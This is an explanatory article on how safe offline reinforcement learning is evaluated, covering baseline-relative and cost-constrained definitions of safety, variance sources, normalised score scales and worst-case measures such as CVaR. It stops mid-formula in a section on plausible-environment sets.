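# Evaluation metrics for safe offline reinforcement learning

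## What is evaluated, and two meanings of safety

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a program to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the next one must deal with. Usually the program learns online, by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from records of decisions that people or other programs have already made, and it doesn't act on its own decisions until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where records of real patients' treatment already exist but letting a partly trained program treat patients would be unacceptable. The drawback is that people may not discover that a program makes bad decisions until it is in use, so they rely heavily on the measure used to judge it beforehand.

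### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state (for example, a patient's symptoms and test results) and the decision-maker takes an action (for example, giving a dose of a drug). The environment then produces a numerical reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One pass from start to finish is an episode, or trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

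The environment and the policy both involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Its value, or performance, is the expected return from the starting state. In this literature, ρ(π, M) denotes the value of policy π in environment M, and most scores are attempts to measure it.

In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset 𝒟 of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The data may come from a physician, an older controller or a mixture of several programs. The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, and it is often unknown.

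### Why thin data mislead a learner

A learner that wants to beat the behaviour policy has to do something different from it, and the more it differs, the less the records can tell about the outcome. Many methods bridge the gap with a Q-function: Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *Q-learning*, the classic algorithm of this kind, fits the estimate to a target that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

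$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The problem comes from taking the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose that in state s′ the log holds 500 uses of action A, whose true value is 10, and no uses of B, C or D, whose true value is 4 each. The estimate for A is 10.1. For B, C and D, a neural network has to extrapolate, and it produces 1, 5 and 14. The maximum selects the 14, the least accurate of these estimates, so the policy now prefers D. The 14 also enters the target for every state that leads to s′, which spreads the error backwards through the estimates. An online learner would try D, receive about 4 and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't do this because it can't try D.

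Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and showed how large it can be. They trained two agents at the same time on a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same stream of data. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions that generated the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. When they gave a learner data from an expert, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

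That result came from an algorithm with no protection against the problem, but the same paper introduced a method that keeps the policy close to the data, and many later methods do the same. Some error remains, and its size and direction vary by case. For example, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, reports value estimates that were too pessimistic. A learner's own estimate of its value is a poor measure of its performance because it can be too high or too low.

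Mistakes also accumulate within an episode, because one wrong action can lead to a state unlike anything in the log, where the learner's usual error rate no longer holds. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has the correct action for every logged state and errs at a rate ε on such states. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner could also obtain correct actions for the states that its own policy reaches, the bound would fall to C + Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the constant, the bound falls from 100 mistakes to 1, though the expected number could be lower in either case.

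### Safety as not falling below a baseline

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term". Their own meaning is relative. An organisation already has a policy that it can live with, the baseline policy π_b, which is often the behaviour policy too. A new policy is safe if it is very unlikely to be worse than the baseline by more than a small margin. The formal version is the percentile criterion, which they take from Delage and Mannor (2010):

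$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M) - \zeta \;\big|\; M \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D})\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here ζ is the margin and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the condition. In this version, the probability is taken over environments, many of which are plausible given the data. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the probability must lie on environments in which the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's.

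Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for the one true environment M* instead:

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Since M* is now fixed, the randomness comes from the dataset and the training, so the condition applies to the whole procedure that turns data into a policy. If the baseline has a value of 100 and ζ is 5, a procedure with δ = 0.05 should produce a policy with a value of 95 or more for at least 95% of the possible datasets. An experimenter with a simulator can check this directly by running the procedure on many generated datasets.

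Although the problem is usually called "safe policy improvement", the definition does not guarantee an improvement, because a positive ζ allows performance to decline. The guarantee is also only relative to the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues object that the literature assumes a safe baseline and guarantees nothing about the actual safety of the result. For example, if a vehicle's present controller hits the kerb every day, a new one that hits it just as often still satisfies the definition.

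### Safety as keeping costs under a limit

The other common meaning uses an absolute standard. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, to the reward. A simulated car might incur a cost of 1 for every step that it spends in a hazard zone. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the DSRL benchmark, define the task as

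$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa,$$

where R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of an episode τ, and κ is the cost limit. No baseline appears anywhere.

The constraint limits a policy's average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth has an expected cost of 20, so it meets a limit of 20. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) therefore defines safety separately for trajectories and policies. A trajectory is unsafe if its own cost exceeds the limit, while a policy is safe if its expected cost is within the limit. By these definitions, the policy in this example is safe even though one in ten of its trajectories is unsafe.

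Some papers define safety more strictly. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the expected cost to be exactly zero. Because cost can never be negative, this rules out any violation with a positive probability. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) judges each state separately and counts it as a violation when a function h(s) is above zero. "Safe" in a results table can refer to any of these rules, so readers have to check which one was used.

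A weakness of the cost formulation is that someone must know the right limit in advance, as Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. They propose treating each cost as a negative reward and requiring that, with high probability, the new policy be no more than a margin ζ worse than the baseline on each objective. The user then doesn't have to choose a limit, but safety is again defined relative to the baseline.

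An example shows how much the two standards differ. A delivery robot earns reward for delivering parcels and incurs cost for every second it spends too close to people. The cost limit is 25 and the margin ζ is 5. All values below are exact, so there is no sampling error.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost | Return of at least 95 (baseline minus ζ) | Cost of at most 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
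| Baseline | 100 | 40 | – | fails |
| Fast | 104 | 38 | passes | fails |
| Timid | 60 | 5 | fails | passes |

The fast policy delivers more than the baseline and spends less time near people, so it meets Satija and colleagues' condition on both objectives, but its time near people still exceeds the limit by 50%. The timid policy satisfies the constraint by mostly waiting in a corner, which makes the robot nearly useless. An evaluation of both properties therefore has to report both numbers.

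The definitions also differ in how they treat uncertainty about the values, which nobody knows exactly in practice. The percentile criterion accounts for this uncertainty through δ, while the plain cost constraint has no such term. The constraint limits the true expected cost, which an offline learner can only estimate, so a policy that meets the limit according to that estimate may exceed it in the real environment.

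### Four sources of randomness in a score

Any reported return or cost depends on several random draws. It helps to list them in the order they occur.

**The dataset.** Running the same behaviour policy again would produce a different dataset. Laroche and colleagues note that performance can vary greatly between datasets, so they repeated the whole cycle of generating data, training and scoring 100,000 times in their small test environments. They reported the mean and the average of the worst runs. Galesloot and colleagues repeated their cycle 1,000 times, with fresh data each time. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) trained 5,400 policies on a sepsis treatment task, using 540 combinations of algorithm and settings, and found that the same combination could produce very different policies depending on which part of the data it was trained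 on.

A **training seed** is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. A run is one complete training of one policy. Most benchmark papers vary only the seed. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. Its seeds control initialisation, sampling and the randomness of the evaluation, while the benchmark dataset stays the same. Its "standard deviation over 5 seeds" therefore does not include the variation that would come from collecting the dataset again.

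A policy's quality goes up and down during training, so somebody has to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, to keep. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a practitioner without access to the environment stops at an essentially random point. The paper imitates this by pooling the last 10% of the evaluations made during training over five seeds and reporting the tenth percentile. Each evaluation averages only ten episodes, so some of the low values will come from unlucky episodes rather than bad checkpoints.

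Even after training is finished, a policy's return varies between evaluation episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 10 episodes has a standard error of 6.3, and the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 2. This source of variation is the easiest to reduce, because it requires only more episodes and no new training.

Running more seeds or episodes does not reduce the error due to the dataset, as some invented but plausible numbers show. Suppose the standard deviation due to the dataset is 10, due to the seed 5 and due to single episodes 20, all independent, and the final checkpoint is always kept. A researcher trains five seeds on one dataset and runs ten episodes for each. The variance of the average is 100 + 25/5 + 400/50 = 113, which gives a standard error of 10.6. But the spread between the five seeds reflects only the last two terms, so the researcher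 will typically report about 3.6. Training one seed on each of five datasets takes the same amount of training and lowers the true standard error to 5.7.

The shares are much less clear in real experiments. *CODS* (2026), which studies how to select a useful subset of a dataset, attributes 71% of the variance in its scores to "dataset/configuration", 17% to the seed of the selection step and 12% to the training seed. The 71% includes differences between tasks and algorithms, so it does not measure the effect of redrawing one dataset. On real robots, *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) trained 28 additional agents with new seeds and found that the scores of about 90% of them changed by less than 2%, and the largest change was 6%. Seeds therefore seem to matter little, at least for the retrained agents, which were mostly the best and second best for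 each task.

The algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters, belong in a different category because a person chooses them, but they matter at least as much. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that careful tuning changed both the scores and the ranking of the algorithms they compared.

### Scoring in a simulator

In nearly all the experiments above, the learner sees only the dataset, but the researcher has a simulator of the environment and scores the finished policy by running it there. All 38 tasks in DSRL are simulations. In the small environments of Laroche and colleagues and of Galesloot and colleagues, the true transition probabilities are also known, so the experimenter can compute a policy's exact value. Testing an algorithm this way is sound as long as the simulator is not used in training.

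*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) observes that many papers tune their hyperparameters through extensive, undocumented evaluation in the environment that the learner supposedly never interacted with. *From Observation to Intervention* reports tuning in the environment for its main experiments, then tries to select settings from historical data alone, because a bus operator would have nothing else.

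A hospital or a bus company has no simulator it can fully trust to score a new policy. It can estimate the policy's performance from logged data, where thin coverage is again a problem, or it can try the policy out. Trials in a hospital can harm patients, since each trajectory would be a course of treatment. Even harmless trials are slow. Training and testing the 28 additional robot agents, at 12 trajectories each, took 70 hours.

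## Scaling scores against baseline and optimal policies

A return has no natural unit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a well-trained policy earns about 12,000. In the gridworld that Laroche and colleagues used, where a program has to cross a board of 25 squares, the best possible policy earns 0.6. Anyone who wants to compare or average such results has to rescale them first, and the usual formula is

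$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{\rho(\pi) - L}{U - L},$$

where L is the return that counts as 0 and U is the return that counts as 1. Papers differ in what they choose for L and U, and the choice decides whether a reader can see that a policy did harm.

### Four pairs of reference points

In work on safe policy improvement, L is the value of the baseline and U is the value of the optimal policy π*, which has the highest expected return in the true environment M*. Laroche and colleagues define normalised performance as

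$$\frac{\rho(\pi, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)}{\rho(\pi^*, M^*) - \rho(\pi_b, M^*)}.$$

The baseline scores 0, the optimal policy scores 1, and no policy can score more than 1. The scale was needed for an experiment in which every run had a newly generated environment and a new baseline, so raw values were not comparable across runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the same scale and treats any negative score as a breach of the improvement objective. This is slightly stricter than the percentile criterion, which tolerates a shortfall of ζ. On the normalised scale, that shortfall is ζ divided by the difference between the raw values of the optimal policy and the baseline.

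Benchmarks that are not about safety often have no designated baseline. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a widely used collection of datasets and simulated tasks, therefore measure from a random policy to an expert:

$$100 \times \frac{\rho(\pi) - \rho(\text{random})}{\rho(\text{expert}) - \rho(\text{random})}.$$

A score of 0 is the average return, over 100 episodes, of a program that picks actions uniformly at random. A score of 100 is the return of an expert, and who or what the expert is depends on the domain. The scale is still in use. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists −280.18 and 12,135.0 as the two references for HalfCheetah, so one point equals about 124 units of return. The same two numbers apply to every HalfCheetah dataset, whether the policy that collected it was random, half-trained or expert. That policy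 is the natural baseline, so the baseline's score differs from dataset to dataset.

For the DSRL benchmark, Liu and colleagues take the lowest and highest returns observed on a task:

$$\frac{\rho(\pi) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} \times 100.$$

DSRL scales scores using the lowest and highest returns in the data collected for a task. Both references are constant for the whole task, so they don't change when users filter a dataset to make it harder. (The formula has a factor of 100, but the paper's results table runs from about 0 to 1.) This scale needs no expert or random policy, but its endpoints depend on which trajectories the researchers happened to collect. It also ignores cost. The data come from experts trained under different cost limits, so the trajectory with the highest return may break the limit in force, and a policy that respects the limit may be unable to reach 1.

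Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, object to the expert as a reference. Results in offline learning depend heavily on the training data, they argue, and it "can be too optimistic" to expect expert performance from the records of weak policies. They put the best policy that collected the data in the expert's place. With the random policy still at 0, the formula becomes

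$$\frac{\rho(\pi) - \rho(\text{random})}{\rho(\text{best collector}) - \rho(\text{random})}.$$

If a score of 1 represents the best policy in the log, a score of 1.2 means that the learned policy outperforms every policy in the log, and a score of 0.8 means that it is worse than the best one.

### One policy on all four scales

The gridworld has a baseline worth 0.4 and an optimum worth 0.6. Suppose that a learner produces a policy worth 0.3, a quarter less than the baseline. The other reference points here are assumptions: a random policy earns 0.1, the expert is optimal, the baseline collected all the data, and observed returns range from 0 to 0.7. (A lucky episode can earn more than the optimal policy earns on average, so the highest observed return can lie above 0.6.)

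| Scale | New policy (0.3) | Baseline (0.4) | Optimum (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to optimum | −0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Random to expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Lowest to highest observed return | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Random to best collector | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

The new policy's score is negative only on the first scale. On the random-to-expert scale it gets (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4, which looks like a modest success to anyone who doesn't know that the baseline gets 0.6. Readers can see the harm on the last scale, but only if they compare the score with 1 instead of 0.

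All four scales are linear, so within one task they rank policies in the same order, and anyone who knows the baseline's and the optimum's scores can convert between them. Here the conversion is (0.4 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = −0.5. A paper that uses the D4RL scale therefore loses no information if it also reports the behaviour policy's score. The results tables in D4RL instead have a column for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the logged actions. The cloned policy can perform much worse than the policy it imitates.

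D4RL's results show why a normalised score can't be judged as a gain or a loss without the behaviour policy's own score. In one of its traffic tasks, self-driving cars try to keep traffic flowing around a ring road. A hand-designed controller collected the data and also defines the score of 100, so the baseline is 100. The nine offline algorithms that Fu and colleagues tested scored between −91 and 76, all worse than the controller. On HalfCheetah's "medium" dataset, the best offline score was only 46.3, but this could still be an improvement on the partly trained policy that collected the data. Fu and colleagues report that on robot tasks like this one, offline algorithms could outperform the behaviour policy when its data were suboptimal.

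A third dataset, "medium-expert", mixes equal amounts of data from an expert and a weaker policy. The best offline score on HalfCheetah was 64.7, higher than the earlier 46.3. If the expert in the data is about as good as the reference expert, this score is about 0.65 on Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's scale, because the trained policy performed far worse than that expert.

### When the baseline is nearly optimal

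The baseline-to-optimum scale has a weak point of its own, which is its denominator. Laroche and colleagues generated baselines of a chosen quality by setting

$$\rho(\pi_b) = \eta\,\rho(\pi^*) + (1 - \eta)\,\rho(\tilde\pi),$$

where π̃ is the uniform random policy and η runs from 0.1 (a poor baseline) to 0.9 (a very good one). Subtracting both sides from ρ(π*) gives

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_b) = (1 - \eta)\big(\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\tilde\pi)\big).$$

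The left-hand side is the denominator of the normalised score, and it shrinks towards zero as the baseline improves. If the uniform policy has value 0 and the optimal policy has value 1, the two ends of their range compare as follows.

| | Baseline at 0.9 | Baseline at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Raw loss behind a score of −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Score for a raw loss of 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
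| Score of a policy worth 0 | −9 | −0.11 |

A score of −0.5 can mean a small loss or a large one, depending on the baseline. With the strong baseline, the new policy has a value of 0.85, which is 94% of the baseline's value. With the weak baseline, its value is −0.35, which is worse than acting at random and possible only where rewards can be negative. Rewards are never negative in Laroche and colleagues' random environments, where the program receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A policy that never reaches the goal there has a value of 0, but it scores −9 against the strong baseline and −0.11 against the weak one.

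Laroche and colleagues seem aware of this, since they call −0.5 "still a good performance" when η is 0.9. That description is reasonable in raw terms. The optimal value in their random environments averaged about 0.6, so in a typical environment a score of −0.5 is a raw loss of at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, on a baseline of at least 0.54. The acceptable loss depends on the application, and the user sets it through ζ, which is in raw units. A ζ of 0.05 permits a score of −0.5 in the left column but only −0.06 in the right.

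A small denominator also magnifies measurement error. If an experimenter knows a policy's value to within 0.02, the normalised score is uncertain by 0.2 with the strong baseline and by 0.02 with the weak one. Errors in the reference values are worse. Suppose the true optimum is 1 but the experimenter takes it to be 0.95. With a baseline of 0.9, a raw loss of 0.05 then scores −1 instead of −0.5. If the baseline is optimal, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

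Dividing by the gap between the baseline and optimal scores still makes sense for gains. If the baseline scores 0.9 and the optimal policy scores 1.0, a learner can gain at most 0.1, and the normalised score is the fraction of that gain it achieved. The gap doesn't determine how far a policy can fall below the baseline, so a loss is usually easier to interpret as a raw difference or a percentage of the baseline's value. A paper can report either alongside the normalised score.

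### What this does to averages

Papers commonly average normalised scores over tasks. If Δᵢ is the gap between the two references on task i, the average over n tasks on the baseline-to-optimum scale is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\rho_i(\pi) - \rho_i(\pi_b)}{\Delta_i},$$

so each raw change has a weight of 1/Δᵢ. In the example above, a unit of return on the task with the strong baseline counts nine times as much as on the other. Suppose that a method loses 0.05 on the first task and gains 0.27 on the second. Its scores are −0.5 and 0.3, and their average is −0.1. The average raw change is a gain of 0.11. One summary makes the method look harmful and the other makes it look useful, with no difference in what the policies did.

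The raw average is the more meaningful of the two if both tasks have returns in the same unit, such as patients cured. If the units differ, the raw average is meaningless and the tasks must be weighted somehow. One compromise, for tasks in the same unit, is to divide the total change by the total room for improvement, here 0.22 / 1.0 = 0.22. Another is to count the tasks with negative scores, here one of two. This count doesn't depend on the weights, because the denominator can't change a score's sign as long as the baseline is below the optimum.

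The random-to-expert scale is less prone to tiny denominators, because a random policy and an expert normally score far apart. The weight it gives each task still depends on how good the chosen expert is. AlgaeDICE, one of the algorithms in Fu and colleagues' comparison, scores 15.2, 83.6 and 4.7 on three of the four traffic datasets and 196.4 on the fourth. Its average is 34.5 without the fourth dataset and 75.0 with it. The high score is on a task of merging cars into traffic, where the "expert" is a hand-designed model of human driving. The raw and normalised results together imply raw scores of about 118 for the random policy and about 330 for this expert, compared with 534 for AlgaeDICE. A stronger expert would have lowered every normalised score on that task and reduced the task's weight in the average.

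### What stands in for the optimum

An experimenter can compute the true optimum when the environment is small and fully known. The standard method is dynamic programming. It starts from a guess at the value V(s) of each state and repeatedly applies the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

where R is the expected reward and P the transition probability, until the values stop changing. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum. For the gridworld, with 25 states and four actions, this takes a computer almost no time. A score of 1 can, however, lie beyond what any method could learn from the data. If the log contains no trace of the shortest route to the goal, even an ideal learner may have no evidence that the route exists.

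The update above needs a table with an entry for every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles because it has infinitely many states. For a simulated helicopter, whose position and velocity vary continuously, Laroche et al. and Simão et al. drop the normalised scale and report raw rewards alongside the baseline's. Benchmarks with many tasks need a common scale, so they use a substitute for the optimum.

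D4RL's substitutes for the optimal policy vary by task. For HalfCheetah and similar robots, the expert is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This would not have worked for Adroit, a simulated hand that opens doors and hammers nails, because online soft actor-critic scored −0.2 on the door task, below the random policy. Adroit's expert is a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations and then improved with reinforcement learning. In the traffic tasks and in Maze2D, where a ball moves through a maze, the expert is the controller that collected the data. For a driving simulator, a kitchen robot and AntMaze, Fu and colleagues used an estimate of the highest possible score.

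AntMaze scores are the easiest of these to interpret. A four-legged robot earns 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the maximum return is known and the score can't exceed 100. If a random policy never reaches the goal, the score is the percentage of successful episodes. In the other domains, a score of 100 means only that the policy matches the particular expert used for scaling, and a score of 80 on Adroit isn't comparable to a score of 80 on HalfCheetah.

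A policy scores above 1, or above 100 on some scales, when it beats the upper reference. Behavioural cloning scored 111.9 on the medium-expert dataset of Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a raw return of 3,621 against the expert's 3,234. This is harmless because it only shows that the expert was not optimal. A more troubling case comes from DSRL, where one algorithm reached a reward score of 1.05 on HalfCheetahVel, above the highest return on record for the task, while its cost was 18 times the limit. Liu and colleagues mark it as unsafe, but a reader who looked only at the reward column would rank it first.

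A very high normalized score is a reason to check the reference values. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* applies the D4RL formula to a newer collection of datasets, with the continuous actions divided into 256 discrete options. In its comparison, one method scores 215.42 on medium-quality HalfCheetah data and 4.90 on expert data. With D4RL's reference values, 215.42 would be a return of about 26,500, more than double that of the D4RL expert. A method may do better with varied data than with expert data, but readers need the raw returns and both reference values before they can draw a conclusion about the method from a gap this large.

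Scores can also fall below the lower reference. An algorithm in DSRL scored −0.22 on a task in which a drone flies in circles, so its average return was below the lowest on record. On the random-to-expert scale, a negative score means the policy is worse than random. This is a far weaker warning than a negative score on the baseline-to-optimum scale, because a policy has usually done a lot of damage by the time it falls below random.

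### When the baseline is unknown

So far the baseline's value has been exact, but in practice an organisation may have to estimate it from the log. If the baseline collected all the data, the average logged return is a simple estimate. Suppose the baseline is worth 100, the optimum 110 and a new policy 98, so the true score is −0.2. If the average of 100 logged episodes has a standard error of 2, an estimate of 97 would not be unusual. The score would then be (98 − 97) / (110 − 97) = 0.08, making a policy worse than the baseline look slightly better than it. More logged episodes reduce this error, but better training doesn't, because the error is in the baseline estimate.

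The log may also mix several policies. Suppose half of the gridworld episodes came from an old controller worth 0.2 and half from the current one, worth 0.4. The average logged return is then about 0.3, so a new policy worth 0.3 scores about 0, even though it scores −0.5 against the current controller. The baseline for a safety claim must therefore be the policy now in use rather than the average of a mixed log.

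A harder case is one in which the learning algorithm needs the baseline's action probabilities and not just its value. SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, copies the baseline wherever data are thin, and nobody can write down a physician's exact probabilities. Simão and colleagues estimate them by counting:

$$\hat\pi_b(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)},$$

where N(s, a) is the number of times that action a appears in state s in the log and N(s) is the number of visits to s. For states that never appear, the estimate is uniform. In small random environments, this clone was on average slightly worse than the true baseline when data were scarce, and it caught up quickly as they added trajectories.

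Cloning worked less well on the helicopter task, because its states are continuous and exact counts are impossible. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. With 3,000 logged transitions, a clone based on similarity to logged states scored 1.22, and a neural network trained to predict the logged actions scored 1.47. SPIBB with the similarity-based clone produced policies that averaged 2.23, which is 1.01 (83%) above the clone but 0.04 below the true baseline. Assuming a top reference of 4, the normalised score is 0.36 relative to the clone and −0.02 relative to the true baseline.

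Simão and colleagues avoid this problem by always scoring against the true baseline, which they know because they built it. Only the learner uses the clone. Small differences in their results are still hard to judge because their evaluations of the baseline itself vary, with the lowest 1% at 2.18 or less. A policy identical to the baseline would therefore score slightly below the baseline's average about half the time.

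Outside a simulator the true baseline is not available for scoring, and the guarantee has to absorb the uncertainty. Simão and colleagues prove that an algorithm with margin ζ and failure probability δ keeps a guarantee relative to the true baseline when it uses the counted estimate, but with a failure probability of δ + 2δ′ and a wider margin:

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}.$$

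Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of logged trajectories, and δ′ is the extra risk accepted for the estimate. The formula uses the number of trajectories rather than transitions because steps within a trajectory depend on each other. Changing the algorithm's settings cannot shrink the added term.

For 50 states, four actions, a largest reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, the added term is about 15.7 with 2,000 trajectories. If returns lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the random environments, a margin that wide excludes no possible return. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take nearly 200 million trajectories. The clones in the small random environments did far better than this worst-case bound requires, but a user with only a log can't run their own clone against the original to check whether it does too.

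## Measuring the worst outcomes

An algorithm with a mean normalised score of 0.4 improves on the baseline on average, but an organisation that trains and deploys one policy gets only one draw from the distribution behind that average. A poor policy may also stay in use for a long time. Laroche and colleagues point out that engineers often can't quickly patch a system that runs on many devices, and that a clinical treatment's outcome may take years to appear.

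### Ten runs and four measures

Suppose a researcher trains an algorithm ten times, each time on a new dataset, and the policies have normalised performances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and −1.8. The mean is 0.40 and the median is 0.65. Nine policies beat the baseline, but the tenth falls below it by 1.8 times the distance between the baseline and the optimum.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
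|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Lowest outcome | −1.8 |
| 10th percentile | Point with a tenth of the outcomes below it | 0.0 |
| 10%-CVaR | Mean of the worst tenth of the outcomes | −1.8 |
| Share below the baseline | Fraction of runs with a negative score | 10% |

The minimum is easy to understand but hard to compare between papers. Adding runs can lower it but never raise it, so an algorithm evaluated over 1,000 runs will usually have a worse minimum than the same algorithm evaluated over ten.

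The share of runs below the baseline is the closest of the four to the percentile criterion. Counting only runs that fall short by more than ζ makes the share an estimate of the failure probability that δ limits. The share doesn't measure the size of a failure, so a run at −0.01 counts as much as one at −1.8.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. To compute the X%-CVaR, sort the n outcomes from lowest to highest, keep the lowest X% and average them:

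$$\text{CVaR}_{X\%} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{(i)}, \qquad k = \frac{nX}{100},$$

where z₍₁₎ is the lowest outcome. With ten runs and X = 10, k is 1, so the 10%-CVaR is the worst run. The 20%-CVaR is (−1.8 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.8. If k is not a whole number, the last outcome gets a partial weight. The 25%-CVaR covers two and a half runs and equals (−1.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2.5 = −0.54.

### Why the percentile and the CVaR differ

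The 10th percentile of 0.0 is interpolated; no run scored 0.0. Common statistical software places the 10th percentile of ten sorted values at position 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, nine tenths of the way from the worst run to the second worst. These two scores are 2.0 apart, so the percentile is −1.8 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 0.0. The second-worst run therefore has a weight of 0.9 and the worst run only 0.1, while the 10%-CVaR depends entirely on the worst run.

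Another convention defines the 10th percentile as the lowest outcome with at least a tenth of the runs at or below it. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) defines its quantiles this way. Under this rule, the 10th percentile of the same ten runs is −1.8, so whether the algorithm appears to match the baseline or fail badly depends on a software setting.

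The choice of convention matters less with more runs, but a percentile still doesn't measure how bad the runs below it are. Suppose 9 of 100 runs score −1.8 and the other 91 score 0.2 or more, with several at exactly 0.2. The 10th percentile is 0.2 under either convention, and the 10%-CVaR is (9 × −1.8 + 0.2) / 10 = −1.6. If the nine bad runs had scored −18 instead, the percentile would still be 0.2, but the CVaR would be about −16.2.

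Papers also define CVaR differently, which can change the result. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected value of outcomes at or below the α-quantile. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates it by adding up every outcome at or below the k-th lowest and dividing by k. Both match the average of the k lowest outcomes when no two outcomes are equal, but ties can make them differ from it. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and fails in 3 of 100 episodes. Its worst ten episodes are three 0s and seven 1s, so the 10%-CVaR is 0.7. But the tenth-lowest outcome is 1, and all 100 episodes are at or below it. The 2019 definition therefore gives 0.97, and the 2020 formula gives 97 / 10 = 9.7, even though no episode can earn more than 1.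 The 2020 paper also measures α from the opposite end, so α = 0 gives the mean and α = 0.9 gives the average of the worst tenth, which most papers on offline learning write as CVaR₀.₁.

### The worst plausible environment

A list of run scores can't show how a policy would do in the worst of the environments that fit the log. For this, Laroche and colleagues consider a set Ξ of plausible environments, whose transition probabilities and rewards stay close to those estimated from the log. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest expected return in this set:

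$$\min_{M \in \Xi} \rho(\pi, M).$$

The size of the set depends on how often each action appears in the data. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow the transition probabilities for action a in state s to differ from the estimate by a total of at most

$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \log \frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

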